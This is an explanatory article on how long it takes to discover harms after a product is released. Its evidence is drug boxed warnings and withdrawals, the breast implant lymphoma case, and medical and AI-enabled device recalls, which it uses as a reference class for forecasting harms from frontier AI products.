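# How long it takes to discover the harms of a widely deployed technology

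## Why harms surface after release, and which interval to time

Some harms of a product are discovered only after it has gone on sale and many people have used it, which can take months or decades. Medicine has the best-dated record of these delays, because regulators log when they approve a drug or device and when they warn about it, recall it or take it off the market. A forecaster can use that record to estimate how long harms might go unnoticed in a newer technology, such as frontier AI products. These are widely available products, like chatbots and coding agents, that run on the most capable general-purpose AI models.

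This kind of forecast starts from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. To predict how long a new drug's worst side effect will take to reach its label, a forecaster first looks up how long that took for earlier drugs, then adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new one. The forecaster has to decide which cases belong in the class and which interval to measure in each, and the choice of interval alone can change the answer by decades.

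### What testing before release can miss

Drug makers test a drug on volunteers before selling it. According to *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002), these trials miss serious reactions because they often have too few participants, follow them for a limited time, and draw on selected groups of patients.

The rule of three estimates how common a harm could be when a trial finds no cases of it. Suppose *n* people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm. If the true rate of the harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A trial with 3,000 participants and no cases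 is therefore compatible with a rate as high as about 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to about a thousand of them could suffer a harm that nobody saw in the trial.

The rule also works in the other direction. For a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a harm that strikes 1 person in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 participants. But one case is rarely enough to show that a product is harmful. A single heart attack in a trial of middle-aged people is weak evidence against the drug, since some of them would have had heart attacks anyway. When an outcome has a high background rate, meaning that it is common among people who do not use the product, researchers need many extra cases before they can tell that anything is wrong. The rule of three therefore gives a minimum, and the number of participants needed is often much larger.

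It also covers only harms that appear during follow-up. Latency is the time between a person's exposure and the appearance of the harm in that person, and a one-year trial of any size will miss a harm with a latency of ten years. For example, some women with breast implants develop anaplastic large cell lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, in the scar tissue around the implant. The review *Textured vs. Smooth Breast Implants Using the Jones Criteria* gives estimates of the risk from 1 in 3,817 to 1 in 30,000, so by the rule of three a trial would need about 11,500 to 90,000 women to have a good chance of one case. But the review *Unveiling the Controversy* describes a study by Cordeiro and colleagues of 3,546 women who received coarsely textured implants at one cancer center. Ten developed the lymphoma, or 1 in 355, and the median time to diagnosis was 11.5 years. At that rate about 1,100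 women would have been enough, provided that they were followed for well over a decade.

Doctors also prescribe drugs to kinds of patients who were not in the trials. Regulators approved the drug cisapride for night-time reflux in adults. Many pediatricians then prescribed it to infants, and Lasser and colleagues cite reports that 24 of those infants died. A larger or longer trial in adults would not have measured the risk to infants.

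However, a late withdrawal doesn't always mean a late discovery. Researchers had linked alosetron to ischemic colitis (bowel damage from a poor blood supply) before its approval in February 2000. The drug left the US market that November because of the same harm. Those nine months measure how long it took to act on a known risk, so a forecaster would be wrong to count them as time to discovery.

### How products reach the market and how regulators pull them back

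A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States submits its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves the drug if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks for the use on the label. If a danger emerges later, the FDA can require a boxed warning, the most prominent safety warning on a prescription drug's label. The agency reserves these warnings for problems that may lead to death or serious injury, and ordinarily bases them on clinical data, though serious toxicity in animals can be enough. A withdrawal takes the drug off the market. Lasser and colleagues counted a withdrawal as safety-related if the FDA initiated it for safety reasons, or if the manufacturer voluntarily withdrew the drug after life-threatening reactions were discovered.

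*In re Allergan Biocell*, a New Jersey state court opinion, describes the two main routes by which devices reach the market. The highest-risk devices (Class III) need premarket approval, for which makers must submit full reports of their safety and effectiveness studies. Most moderate-risk devices (Class II) need only 510(k) clearance, which rests on a finding that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Clearance rarely involves clinical data, so for many devices the first large test in people is ordinary use.

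When a device proves faulty, the company usually recalls it, which can mean removing it, repairing it or sending out new instructions. The FDA grades recalls by severity. Class I is for faults that could cause serious injury or death, and Class III is for the least serious. (The numbering runs opposite to that of the devices themselves, where Class III is the riskiest.)

### The dates to keep apart

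Release is the date a product becomes available to its ordinary users. For drugs and devices, researchers usually approximate it by the date of approval or clearance, as Lasser and colleagues did. At least five events follow, not always in the same order. Somebody suffers the harm for the first time, perhaps without anyone connecting it to the product. Somebody records a case and suspects the product. People inside the company learn of cases. A regulator, company or research group publicly treats the harm as probably real. An authority or the manufacturer issues an official warning, or recalls or withdraws the product.

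The three intervals that matter most for forecasting all start at release and end at one of these dates. Time to first report ends with the first recorded case in which someone suspects the product. Time to recognition ends when a regulator, company or research group publicly treats the harm as probably real, and time to action ends with the official warning, recall or withdrawal. Latency, by contrast, starts anew with each user. All four are measured in calendar time, which can mislead when few people use a product in its early years. Exposure, the amount of use in users or person-years (one person using the product for one year), better measures how much chance a harm has had to appear.

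Most medical studies measure time to action because official acts have exact dates. The date of the first harm usually goes unrecorded, and doctors report only a small share of the reactions they see. Even official dates depend on the conventions a study uses. Lasser and colleagues dated each boxed warning to 1 January of the cover year of the first *Physicians' Desk Reference* (an annual compendium of drug labels) to carry it, so a warning issued in spring would be dated to the following January.

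### Lymphoma and textured breast implants

The implant lymphoma has reasonably good documentation for nearly every one of these dates, and it still has no single time to discovery.

A forecaster could defend any of several release dates for textured breast implants, depending on what counts as the product. *History of breast implants* (Santanelli di Pompeo, Paolini and colleagues, 2022) describes implants with a rough coating of polyurethane foam that went on sale in 1968. Manufacturers began texturing the silicone shell itself in the late 1980s, so that tissue could grow into the surface and hold the implant in place. Harz, relying on the plaintiffs' complaint, gives 1987 as the year the company that later became part of Allergan brought its first textured implant to market through 510(k) clearance, which fits the journal history. The FDA then granted premarket approval to Allergan's textured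 BIOCELL line in stages, starting with saline-filled implants in May 2000, followed by silicone-filled ones in November 2006 and a further silicone type in February 2013.

The first report of a harm is easier to date than the first harm. *Anaplastic T-cell lymphoma in proximity to a saline-filled breast implant* (Keech and Creech, 1997) was the first published case of breast implant-associated anaplastic large cell lymphoma. The patient had a mass in her right breast four years after implantation, according to the review *Breast Implant-associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*. Nobody knows when the first harm occurred. Doctors may well have recorded earlier cases as ordinary lymphoma, since the disease had no separate classification at the time. The main US cancer registry gave it a code only in 2021, according to *A Rare Case of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*.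 In the FDA's *Medical Device Reports of Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma*, the median time from a woman's last implant to diagnosis is 8 years and the range is 0 to 40, but the interval is missing for more than a third of cases. Counting from the last implant also understates latency for women who had earlier implants replaced.

Recognition took longer, and its date is a matter of judgment. In 2008 Dutch researchers compared the implant histories of women with and without this lymphoma, and the review *Current Progress in Breast Implant-Associated Anaplastic Large Cell Lymphoma* credits them with finding the association first. CancerNetwork reported an odds ratio of 18.2, meaning the odds of having implants were about 18 times as high among the women with the lymphoma as in the comparison group. The researchers still wanted more studies. On 26 January 2011 the FDA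 (2011) announced a "possible association". It had found 34 cases in the literature and had heard of about 60 in all, among 5 to 10 million women with implants.

The harm was detectable from 34 cases among millions of women because almost nobody otherwise gets this lymphoma in the breast. The FDA's safety communication of the same day put the background rate at about 3 per 100 million women a year. At that rate, even if 10 million women had been at risk throughout the 13 years that the agency's literature search covered, chance alone would have produced about four cases.

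January 2011 seems the best single choice, though it is arguable whether a "possible association" amounts to treating the harm as probably real. The FDA hedged its wording, but it also said that it would work with manufacturers to change their labels, which would make little sense for a harm it thought unlikely. A stricter reader could choose 2016, when the World Health Organization recognized the lymphoma as a distinct disease, or 2017, when, as RAPS's *FDA concurs with WHO on rare lymphoma* reported, the FDA endorsed that classification. Santanelli di Pompeo and colleagues report that a European Commission scientific committee, asked in 2017, still found too little information for a robust risk assessment, and accepted a causal link only after the Commission asked again in 2019.

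At least some manufacturers knew of cases by January 2011, because the FDA learned of some of its cases from them, but no date is available for when they first knew. According to the federal opinion *In re Allergan Biocell* (Martinotti, 2021), plaintiffs allege that Allergan knew much earlier and concealed the risk by failing to report cases properly. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Case Management Order No. 42* set pretrial deadlines, beginning on 27 July 2026, for the first two test trials. The date a company learned of a harm tends to emerge through lawsuits, years after the other dates, if it emerges at all.

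Official action came in steps. A warning about the lymphoma went onto the BIOCELL label in 2013, according to Harz (again from the complaint), at least two years after the FDA had promised work on labels "in the coming months". BIOCELL implants lost their European certification in December 2018, and France banned coarsely textured implants in April 2019. On 2 May 2019 the FDA declined to ban any implant, according to National Law Review's *FDA Declines to Ban Breast Implants* (2019). Twelve weeks later, on 24 July, the FDA asked Allergan for a recall, citing 573 known cases, 33 deaths and a risk about six times that of other makers' textured implants. Allergan announced a worldwide recall the same day. Sources disagree about when it became a Class I recall. Martinotti dates the notice to 29 July, while OR Manager dates the designation to 12 September. The difference is small compared with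 a lag of three decades, but it could decide a forecast with a deadline at the end of August.

Harm continued after the recall because the FDA advised women without symptoms to keep their implants. By 30 June 2024, the FDA had counted 1,380 cases and 64 deaths.

The table gives the intervals in years, rounded, taking the middle of the year where only the year is known.

| End event | From the first textured implant (1987) | From approval of saline BIOCELL (May 2000) | From approval of silicone BIOCELL (November 2006) |
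|---|---|---|---|
| First published case (1997) | 10 | before approval | before approval |
| Dutch study (2008) | 21 | 8 | 2 |
| FDA announcement (January 2011) | 24 | 11 | 4 |
| Label warning (2013) | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| US recall (July 2019) | 32 | 19 | 13 |

The time to discover this one harm ranges from 2 to 32 years, depending on which dates are used. The short figures in the right-hand column make the system look faster at finding the harm than it was, because doctors had published cases from earlier implants well before the silicone BIOCELL models were approved. For a question about textured surfaces in general, 1987 is the better starting date. This problem is likely to be worse for AI products, because their makers release new versions far more often than implant makers do. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether to restart the count for each new version.

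A forecast must therefore name its start and end events. Without them, a question such as "How long until we discover this chatbot's harms?" has no definite answer. A forecaster could instead ask how long after the chatbot's public release a national regulator will issue its first official warning about a given harm, and compare the answer with medical figures that run from approval to warning.

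## How long drug harms took to reach a warning or withdrawal

Published estimates of the median time from a drug's release to an official safety action range from 2 to 18 years. Most of that spread exists because researchers looked at different drugs and counted different actions, so the figures conflict less than they seem to.

### New drugs followed from approval

Lasser and colleagues studied 548 prescription drugs, each with a new active ingredient, that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999. They searched every annual edition of the *Physicians' Desk Reference* for boxed warnings added after a drug first appeared there. By 2000, 45 of the drugs had gained such a warning and 16 had left the market for safety reasons. Five drugs were in both groups, so 56 drugs (10.2%) were affected. That share underestimates the long-run risk because some drugs were still new. A drug approved in 1998, for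 example, had been on the market for only about two years. Using the Kaplan–Meier method, which accounts for unequal follow-up, the researchers estimated a 20% chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal over 25 years.

Lasser and colleagues counted 81 withdrawals and new boxed warnings, with some drugs having several. Half of these events came within 7 years of approval, and half of the withdrawals alone came within 2 years.

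The two-year figure rests on only 16 drugs, and it is probably too short for a harm that nobody suspects at release, because some fast withdrawals, such as alosetron's, involved harms that were already known. The FDA approved the antibiotic grepafloxacin despite reports of a heart-rhythm disturbance and two possible deaths, and the drug later left the market for the same reason. In a statement accompanying the study, co-author Sidney Wolfe said the harm from the muscle relaxant rapacuronium had also appeared in clinical trials before approval. Wolfe mentioned no such early sign for the cholesterol drug cerivastatin, which stayed on sale for nearly four years and caused 31 deaths from muscle breakdown.

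*Safety of drugs not known for years, study says* (2002) reported that Robert Temple and Martin Himmel of the FDA had criticized the study's dating in an editorial. They pointed out that labels can change at any time, but the *Physicians' Desk Reference* can change only with a new edition. The resulting error should be about a year at most for each warning, which matters little for a median of seven years. It doesn't affect the two-year figure, because Lasser and colleagues took withdrawal dates from the FDA.

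*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2014) extended the work to 748 drugs approved from 1975 to 2009 and, with longer follow-up, found a much later median for boxed warnings. According to The Hospitalist's *Expediting drug approvals may compromise safety* (2014), 114 of the drugs received at least one boxed warning and 32 left the market for safety reasons. Half of the boxed warnings came after the drug had been on sale for 12 years, and safety withdrawals came as late as 30 years after release.

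The jump from 7 years to 12 has two likely causes. First, the 7-year figure includes withdrawals, which tend to come early. If all 16 withdrawals in the first study came within 7 years, only about 25 of its 65 boxed warnings did, so the median for warnings alone was longer than 7 years. Second, the later study followed the oldest drugs for about a decade longer, so it could include warnings that came very late. The published figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

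*Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval process?* (Wolfe, 2014) recommended a "seven year rule", under which patients wait at least seven years before taking a new drug that isn't a breakthrough. If the median time to a boxed warning is 12 years, more than half of these warnings come after the seven-year wait.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) studied 222 products that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, including 39 biologics (products such as antibodies), which Lasser and colleagues had left out. It followed them until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. It also counted a broader set of events than Lasser and colleagues did: safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, which are public notices about new risks. Of the 222 products, 71 (32%) had at least one such event.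 The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years, and the middle half of these times lay between 2.5 and 6.0 years.

The 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and 3 withdrawals. Caleb Alexander, a Johns Hopkins drug-safety researcher who did not work on the study, cautioned in KFF Health News' *Nearly 1 In 3 Recent FDA Drug Approvals Followed By Major Safety Actions* that the problems ranged from relatively minor to serious.

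These medians describe only the drugs that ended up with an event, so they don't give the odds for a new drug. By Downing's median of 4.2 years, about half of the 71 affected products had had a safety event, which is 16% of all 222 products. Likewise, only about 1.5% of the drugs in Lasser's cohort left the market within two years. A forecaster needs both the chance that a harm ever leads to action and the time it takes if it does.

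### Withdrawn drugs traced back to their launch

In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson collected products that at least one country had withdrawn because of adverse reactions, nearly all between 1953 and 2013, and searched the literature for the first report of the reaction responsible. This method can show how long somebody had suspected the harm before the regulator acted, which studies that follow drugs from approval to a label change don't show.

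For the 286 products launched after 1960, the median time from launch to the first report of harm was 4 years, with an interquartile range (the middle half of cases) of 1 to 10 years. The median time from that report to the first withdrawal in any country was 3 years (interquartile range 0 to 8), and the median from launch to withdrawal was 10 years (interquartile range 3 to 19). Across all 462 products, some of them very old, the corresponding medians were 8, 6 and 18 years.

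The 4 and the 3 don't add up to 10 because medians of skewed quantities usually don't add. A long delay at either stage makes a drug's total long, and different drugs are delayed at different stages. Recognition of the harm falls somewhere between the first report and the withdrawal, but Onakpoya and colleagues did not date it.

First reports of harm came sooner after launch for newer drugs. The researchers attribute this to better monitoring and reporting, but part of the trend comes from how they chose the sample, since a drug launched in 2005 could enter it only if some country had withdrawn it by 2013. The delay between first report and withdrawal did not shorten consistently for drugs launched after 1960. The selection effect should have made this delay look shorter for recent drugs too, so this is fairly good evidence that action did not speed up. Drugs whose harms were reported soon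 after launch were also not withdrawn any faster after the first report.

Even after reported deaths, withdrawal was often slow. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015) found 95 drugs for which authorities or manufacturers had given deaths as a reason for withdrawal. Of the 81 launched after 1950, 31 (38%) were withdrawn in at least one country within a year of the first reported death, and 12 (15%) in the second year. The other 38 (47%) were not withdrawn anywhere for more than two years. As in the larger study, first reports came sooner for newer drugs, but the delay between the first reported death and withdrawal had not shortened over 60 years.

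The average delay was 4 years when people died at normal doses and 13 years when they died of overdoses, perhaps because regulators can treat an overdose as a problem with how people use the drug. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, but no country withdrew the drug until Norway and Sweden did in 1974. Sweden let it back onto the market in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

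Delay can be reasonable, because a first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, and many such suspicions turn out to be wrong. Regulators also seem to require stronger evidence than they once did. Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) found that case reports were the best evidence behind 85% of the withdrawals of drugs launched in the 1950s, but only 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008 (9 of 26, so the figure is uncertain). If regulators increasingly wait for controlled studies, the delay could stay the same even when first reports come earlier.

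Some delays are harder to excuse because the FDA had already put a warning about the same danger on a closely related drug. Abruptly stopping some beta-blockers, a family of heart and blood-pressure drugs, can worsen coronary artery disease. Lasser and colleagues found that timolol got a boxed warning about this in 1983, metoprolol in 1985 and atenolol in 1987, while the entries for three other beta-blockers had no such warning. The four-year gap between timolol and atenolol is therefore a poor measure of how long the danger took to discover.

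### Cohorts published since 2024

The newest studies report shorter medians, mostly because they count milder actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020. Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early indicator, such as tumor shrinkage, before anyone has confirmed that patients benefit. By April 2025, 36 of the drugs (69%) had at least one safety action, and the median time to the first was 2.2 years (interquartile range 1.3 to 3.8). But 33 of the 52 had new entries in the ordinary warnings section of the label, which neither Lasser nor Downing counted. Only 6 gained a boxed warning, and 2 left the market for safety reasons.

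Drug labels often gain more serious warnings after the first. In *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* (2025), a Slovenian study of US labels, Stefanovski, Manevski and colleagues examined 37 cancer drugs that had been on the market for at least ten years. The average label listed 5.1 serious warnings at approval and 8.5 ten years later. Thirty of the drugs (81%) gained at least one new serious warning five or more years after approval, and nine gained one after more than ten years. But only two drugs (5%) gained a boxed warning after year five. Boxed warnings for these drugs therefore seem to come early compared with Frank's 12-year median, though the sample is small and most of the drugs had not been on sale long enough for a proper comparison.

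Japan offers a cleaner test of whether things have sped up, because researchers there applied the same measure to two successive decades. In 2013 the country began requiring a published risk management plan for each new drug. Kameyama, Hosaka and Maeda (2024), in *Has risk management plan system influenced the speed of package insert revisions in Japan?*, timed the addition of serious reactions to drug labels in the ten years before the change and the ten years after. The median was 32 months from approval in both periods. (Each period included only drugs approved within it, so no lag could exceed ten years, and the true medians are probably longer.)

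The plans also listed few of the harms that emerged later. Of the 140 later additions for which Kameyama and colleagues had the necessary information, only 14 concerned reactions the plan had listed as safety concerns at approval.

The type of harm made far more difference than the reform. After 2013 the median was 10 months for metabolic and nutritional disorders, mostly ketoacidosis and dehydration from a new class of diabetes drugs. For eye disorders it was 79.5 months, based on only four cases. Kameyama and colleagues suggest that labels changed quickly where many patients took the drug and its mechanism made it easy to judge whether it had caused the harm. The slower additions often involved newer cancer drugs with fewer patients and less familiar mechanisms.

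There is less European evidence on the lag from approval to a warning or withdrawal, but it shows that differences between countries can be large or small. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* compared notices from the French, Dutch, Spanish and British regulators about medicines approved between 2001 and 2010. When two agencies issued the same notice, their dates typically differed by two weeks or less. US and EU decisions can differ permanently. Bindel and Seifert (2026), in *US postmarketed drug removals*, counted 166 drugs that had left the US market since 1955, for commercial as well as safety reasons. Twenty-five are still on sale in at least one EU country, including 15 that the FDA itself had withdrawn.

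Bindel and Seifert also describe the mistaken withdrawal of doxylamine, a treatment for nausea in pregnancy. Its manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Later research disproved the link, and the drug returned in 2013. Data on time to action can therefore include a few cases in which the suspected harm wasn't real.

The recent studies show that lesser warnings begin within two or three years and continue for at least a decade. They don't show that regulators have become faster at acting on serious harms.

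### Why the medians differ

The table sets the main results side by side. All the times are in years.

| Study | Products | Start | End event | Follow-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasser and colleagues | 548 new US drugs, 1975–1999 | Approval | Withdrawal | To 2000 | Half within 2 |
| Lasser and colleagues | Same | Approval | Any new boxed warning or withdrawal | To 2000 | Half within 7 |
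| Frank and colleagues | 748 new US drugs, 1975–2009 | Approval | New boxed warning | At least 30 years for the oldest drugs | Half after 12 |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 new US drugs and biologics, 2001–2010 | Approval | First withdrawal, boxed warning or safety communication | Median 11.7 years | Median 4.2 |
| Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) | 286 withdrawn products launched after 1960 | Launch | First report | Withdrawals to 2013 | Median 4 |
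| Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) | Same | Launch | First withdrawal in any country | Withdrawals to 2013 | Median 10 |
| Onakpoya and colleagues (2016) | Same | First report | First withdrawal in any country | Withdrawals to 2013 | Median 3 |
| Onakpoya and colleagues (2015) | 81 drugs withdrawn over deaths, launched after 1950 | First reported death | First withdrawal in any country | Withdrawals to 2013 | 47% after more than 2 |
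| Kameyama and colleagues | 149 serious reactions added to Japanese labels, 2013–2023 | Approval | Addition to label | Up to 10 years | Median 2.7 |
| Mooghali and colleagues | 52 US cancer drugs with accelerated approval, 2011–2020 | Approval | First safety action, including ordinary label warnings | At least 4 years | Median 2.2 |

The difference between the medians probably comes mostly from which event each study counts. A regulator can add a line to a label on fairly modest evidence, but a boxed warning requires a grave risk, and a withdrawal usually requires a judgment that no warning would be enough. Counting only the first event for each drug also shortens the median. A drug with boxed warnings in years 3, 8 and 14 would contribute only the 3 to Downing's median but could contribute all three numbers to Lasser's.

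Withdrawal took 2 years in one study and 10 in another because the studies included different sets of drugs. Lasser and colleagues followed new American drugs from US approval, and none of those drugs could have a lag longer than 25 years. Onakpoya and colleagues collected withdrawals from around the world and measured each lag from the drug's first launch in any country, so a drug launched in 1962 and withdrawn in 2005 added a lag of 43 years. Their method also gives a longer lag to a drug that sold abroad for years before reaching the United States. Lasser's design is better suited to forecasts about a newly released product, but it covers few withdrawals.

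The effect of a drug's launch era is the hardest to estimate. Older drugs have had more time for late harms to appear, so correcting for unfinished follow-up matters most when comparing eras. Regulators have also changed what they demand and how they announce risks. A shorter median for recent launches therefore doesn't by itself show that harms are being found faster.

### Whether faster review led to more warnings

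In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers and set targets for faster decisions. Average approval times fell from 34 months to 16, according to Public Citizen's *Safety Concerns About New Drugs Revealed* (2014). Critics say the agency began to miss harms that a slower review would have caught. If they are right, some harms were discovered only after approval because the review was rushed, and a forecaster should expect more late discoveries from products released in a hurry.

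Frank and colleagues compared drugs approved before and after the act. After up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7% of the later drugs had gained a boxed warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of the earlier ones. The researchers said they could not establish cause. Wolfe, a co-author of the study and the founder of Public Citizen's Health Research Group, argued more strongly for a causal link. He wrote that the average review time for drugs that later left the market had fallen from about three years to one. Of the 39 new drugs approved in 1997, eight eventually left the market for safety reasons. He also cited a 1998 survey in which 19 of 53 FDA medical officers named drugs they had reviewed in the past three years and thought the agency should not have approved.

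A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the act from the effects of other changes in those years. The FDA may have become more willing to issue boxed warnings, or doctors may have become better at reporting reactions. Earlier approval can also raise the number of new warnings without any drop in standards. If a long trial will reveal a harm on a certain date, approving the drug 18 months sooner can mean that the warning is added after approval instead of appearing on the original label.

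Canadian data show how hard these explanations are to tell apart. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 4.2% of new drugs approved between 1990 and 2009 were eventually withdrawn, and that this share did not change across the four five-year approval periods. Reports of adverse reactions rose ninefold from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. Monitoring may have improved while review before approval became laxer, so that the two effects canceled out. The paper concluded that only internal government documents could settle the matter.

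FDA economists reached the opposite conclusion from Frank's. *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006) studied new drugs submitted to the agency between May 1981 and February 2006 and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings before and after the act. At least three of the six authors worked at the FDA, according to the paper's listed affiliations, so both sides in this dispute had a stake in the answer. The data also ended when most drugs approved under the act had been on sale for less than 12 years. If half of boxed warnings take longer than that, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

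Comparing drugs within the same era provides more persuasive evidence. The act's targets gave the FDA deadlines, and Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, led a 2008 study of drugs approved just before those deadlines. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reported the results for 313 drugs approved from 1993 to 2004. Of the 97 approved within two months of the deadline, 14% later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of the rest.

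The FDA disputed the data. Janet Woodcock, who directed its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready. Carpenter then admitted that his team had left out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed others. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reported that the corrected rates were 15% and 5%, which narrowed the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold.

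In a 2002 reply to Lasser's study, Temple and Himmel argued that later label changes are inevitable and that reactions serious enough to change how doctors use a drug are uncommon. They also expected some common causes of withdrawal to become rarer, because companies were testing more carefully for liver damage, heart-rhythm effects and drug interactions. They may have been right about withdrawals, since only 3 of Downing's 222 products were withdrawn for safety reasons, none of them over liver damage. Boxed warnings remained common, with 61 new ones in the same group.

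Downing and colleagues also found that review speed alone poorly predicts later safety events. Products approved close to the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of these events, and those with accelerated approval had 2.2 times the rate. But products reviewed in less than 200 days had less than half the rate of the others, possibly because the evidence for their safety was clearer. Approving a drug while important questions are still open seems riskier than approving it quickly.

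## How long device faults took to reach a recall, including AI-enabled devices

Device recalls are common partly because companies can often repair a faulty device. A dangerous drug can't be repaired, though a regulator can warn about it or take it off the market. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports 1,017 device recalls and 318 drug recalls in fiscal year 2024.

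The interval from a device's clearance or approval to its recall is a time to action, like the drug medians above. But the typical recall addresses a milder problem than a boxed warning does. Of the 3,934 device recalls that began in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 350 (9%) were Class I, the most serious class.

### Why the most heavily tested devices have the most recalls

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, tracked recalls through 2019 for 28,556 devices that reached the US market from 2008 through 2017. Of these, 28,246 had 510(k) clearance and 310 had premarket approval, which requires clinical trials. Allowing for the shorter follow-up of newer devices, the researchers estimated the chance of a recall within nine years at 12.6% for cleared devices and 32.0% for approved ones. For Class I recalls, the estimates were 0.9% and 5.8%. The 32.0% estimate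 is imprecise because so few devices had premarket approval (95% confidence interval 23.1% to 40.8%), but even the low end is well above the rate for cleared devices.

The recall rate for cleared devices seems reliable. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k) Pathway* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) examined 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 through 2023 and found recalls for 11.1% of them, with a median follow-up of 9.6 years.

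Dubin and colleagues found that approved devices were riskier than cleared ones, the opposite of what most earlier studies had found and of the idea they had set out to test. Part of the reason is that approved devices are more dangerous when they fail. The FDA requires trials for implantable pacemakers, but usually not for powered wheelchairs, because a faulty pacemaker can kill its user. Even after a trial has made a pacemaker safer, it can still be more dangerous than a wheelchair.

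Approved devices also get more scrutiny after release. In a study of heart devices with Class I recalls, reported by Healio (2024), the FDA had required follow-up studies for 22 of the devices with premarket approval (48.9%), though 14 of those had reporting delays. It had not required surveillance for any of the cleared devices. Closer scrutiny finds more faults, so differences in detection may explain some of the gap between 12.6% and 32.0%.

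The way the FDA counts devices also widens the gap. A company that significantly changes a cleared device needs a new clearance, so the changed version enters the data as a new device with its own release date. Changes to an approved device are supplements to the original approval, and any recall they cause goes on the original's record. Published medians range from 6.5 to 50 supplements per device. An earlier study, which probably counted supplements as separate devices, counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years and found a Class I recall rate of 0.45%. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals and found 310 devices, with a rate of about 6%. A forecaster who treats every new version of a chatbot as a separate product will get a low rate per product for the same reason.

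### How long high-risk devices took

Dubin and colleagues reported how many devices had recalls but gave no typical time to recall. *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) gives that figure for high-risk devices. It covers 193 devices that received premarket approval from 2014 through 2023, and the median time from approval to recall was 2.6 years. Craven (2026) reported in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices* that 68 of the devices (35.2%) had a serious recall by July 2025 and 20 had a Class I recall. The pivotal studies, the main trials behind an approval, had a median length of only 6 to 9 months.

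Causes that predated approval, such as a flawed design, accounted for 71.7% of the recalls, and causes that arose afterward accounted for only 10.6%. For most of these devices, the lag therefore seems to have been the time it took for an existing fault to cause trouble and for the company to act. Pivotal studies would have to run about four times as long to cover even the median lag, and they would still miss rare faults. The true median is probably somewhat longer than 2.6 years, because devices approved in 2023 had less than three years of follow-up.

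Scrutiny also affects how many device faults are found. The FDA had required a study after approval for some devices, and 40.0% of these had a serious recall, compared with 22.6% of the others. However, the FDA may order such studies for devices it is already worried about, in which case the higher recall rate would partly reflect more dangerous devices.

Some evidence also suggests that devices reviewed faster tend to have more problems later, as with drugs. Stanford Law School's *The Growing Use of the FDA Breakthrough Devices Program and Recalls* cites 2020 research that found high-risk devices given priority review were recalled sooner and more often than those given standard review. It also reports that 17 of the 160 devices that had reached the market through the FDA's breakthrough devices program by mid-2025 had been recalled. That is about the same share as for cleared devices generally,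 but many of the breakthrough devices had been on the market for a much shorter time.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

The FDA keeps a public list of medical devices that use AI. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues checked 950 of these devices against the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty (6.3%) had at least one recall. They had 182 recall events in total, 79 (43.4%) of them within 12 months of clearance. The share of devices still free of recalls was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five.

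Based on these percentages, the risk of a first recall falls with time. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year. Another 1.6% or so did in each of the next two years, and about 0.9% in each of the two after that. Around two-fifths of the devices recalled within five years were therefore first recalled in their first year.

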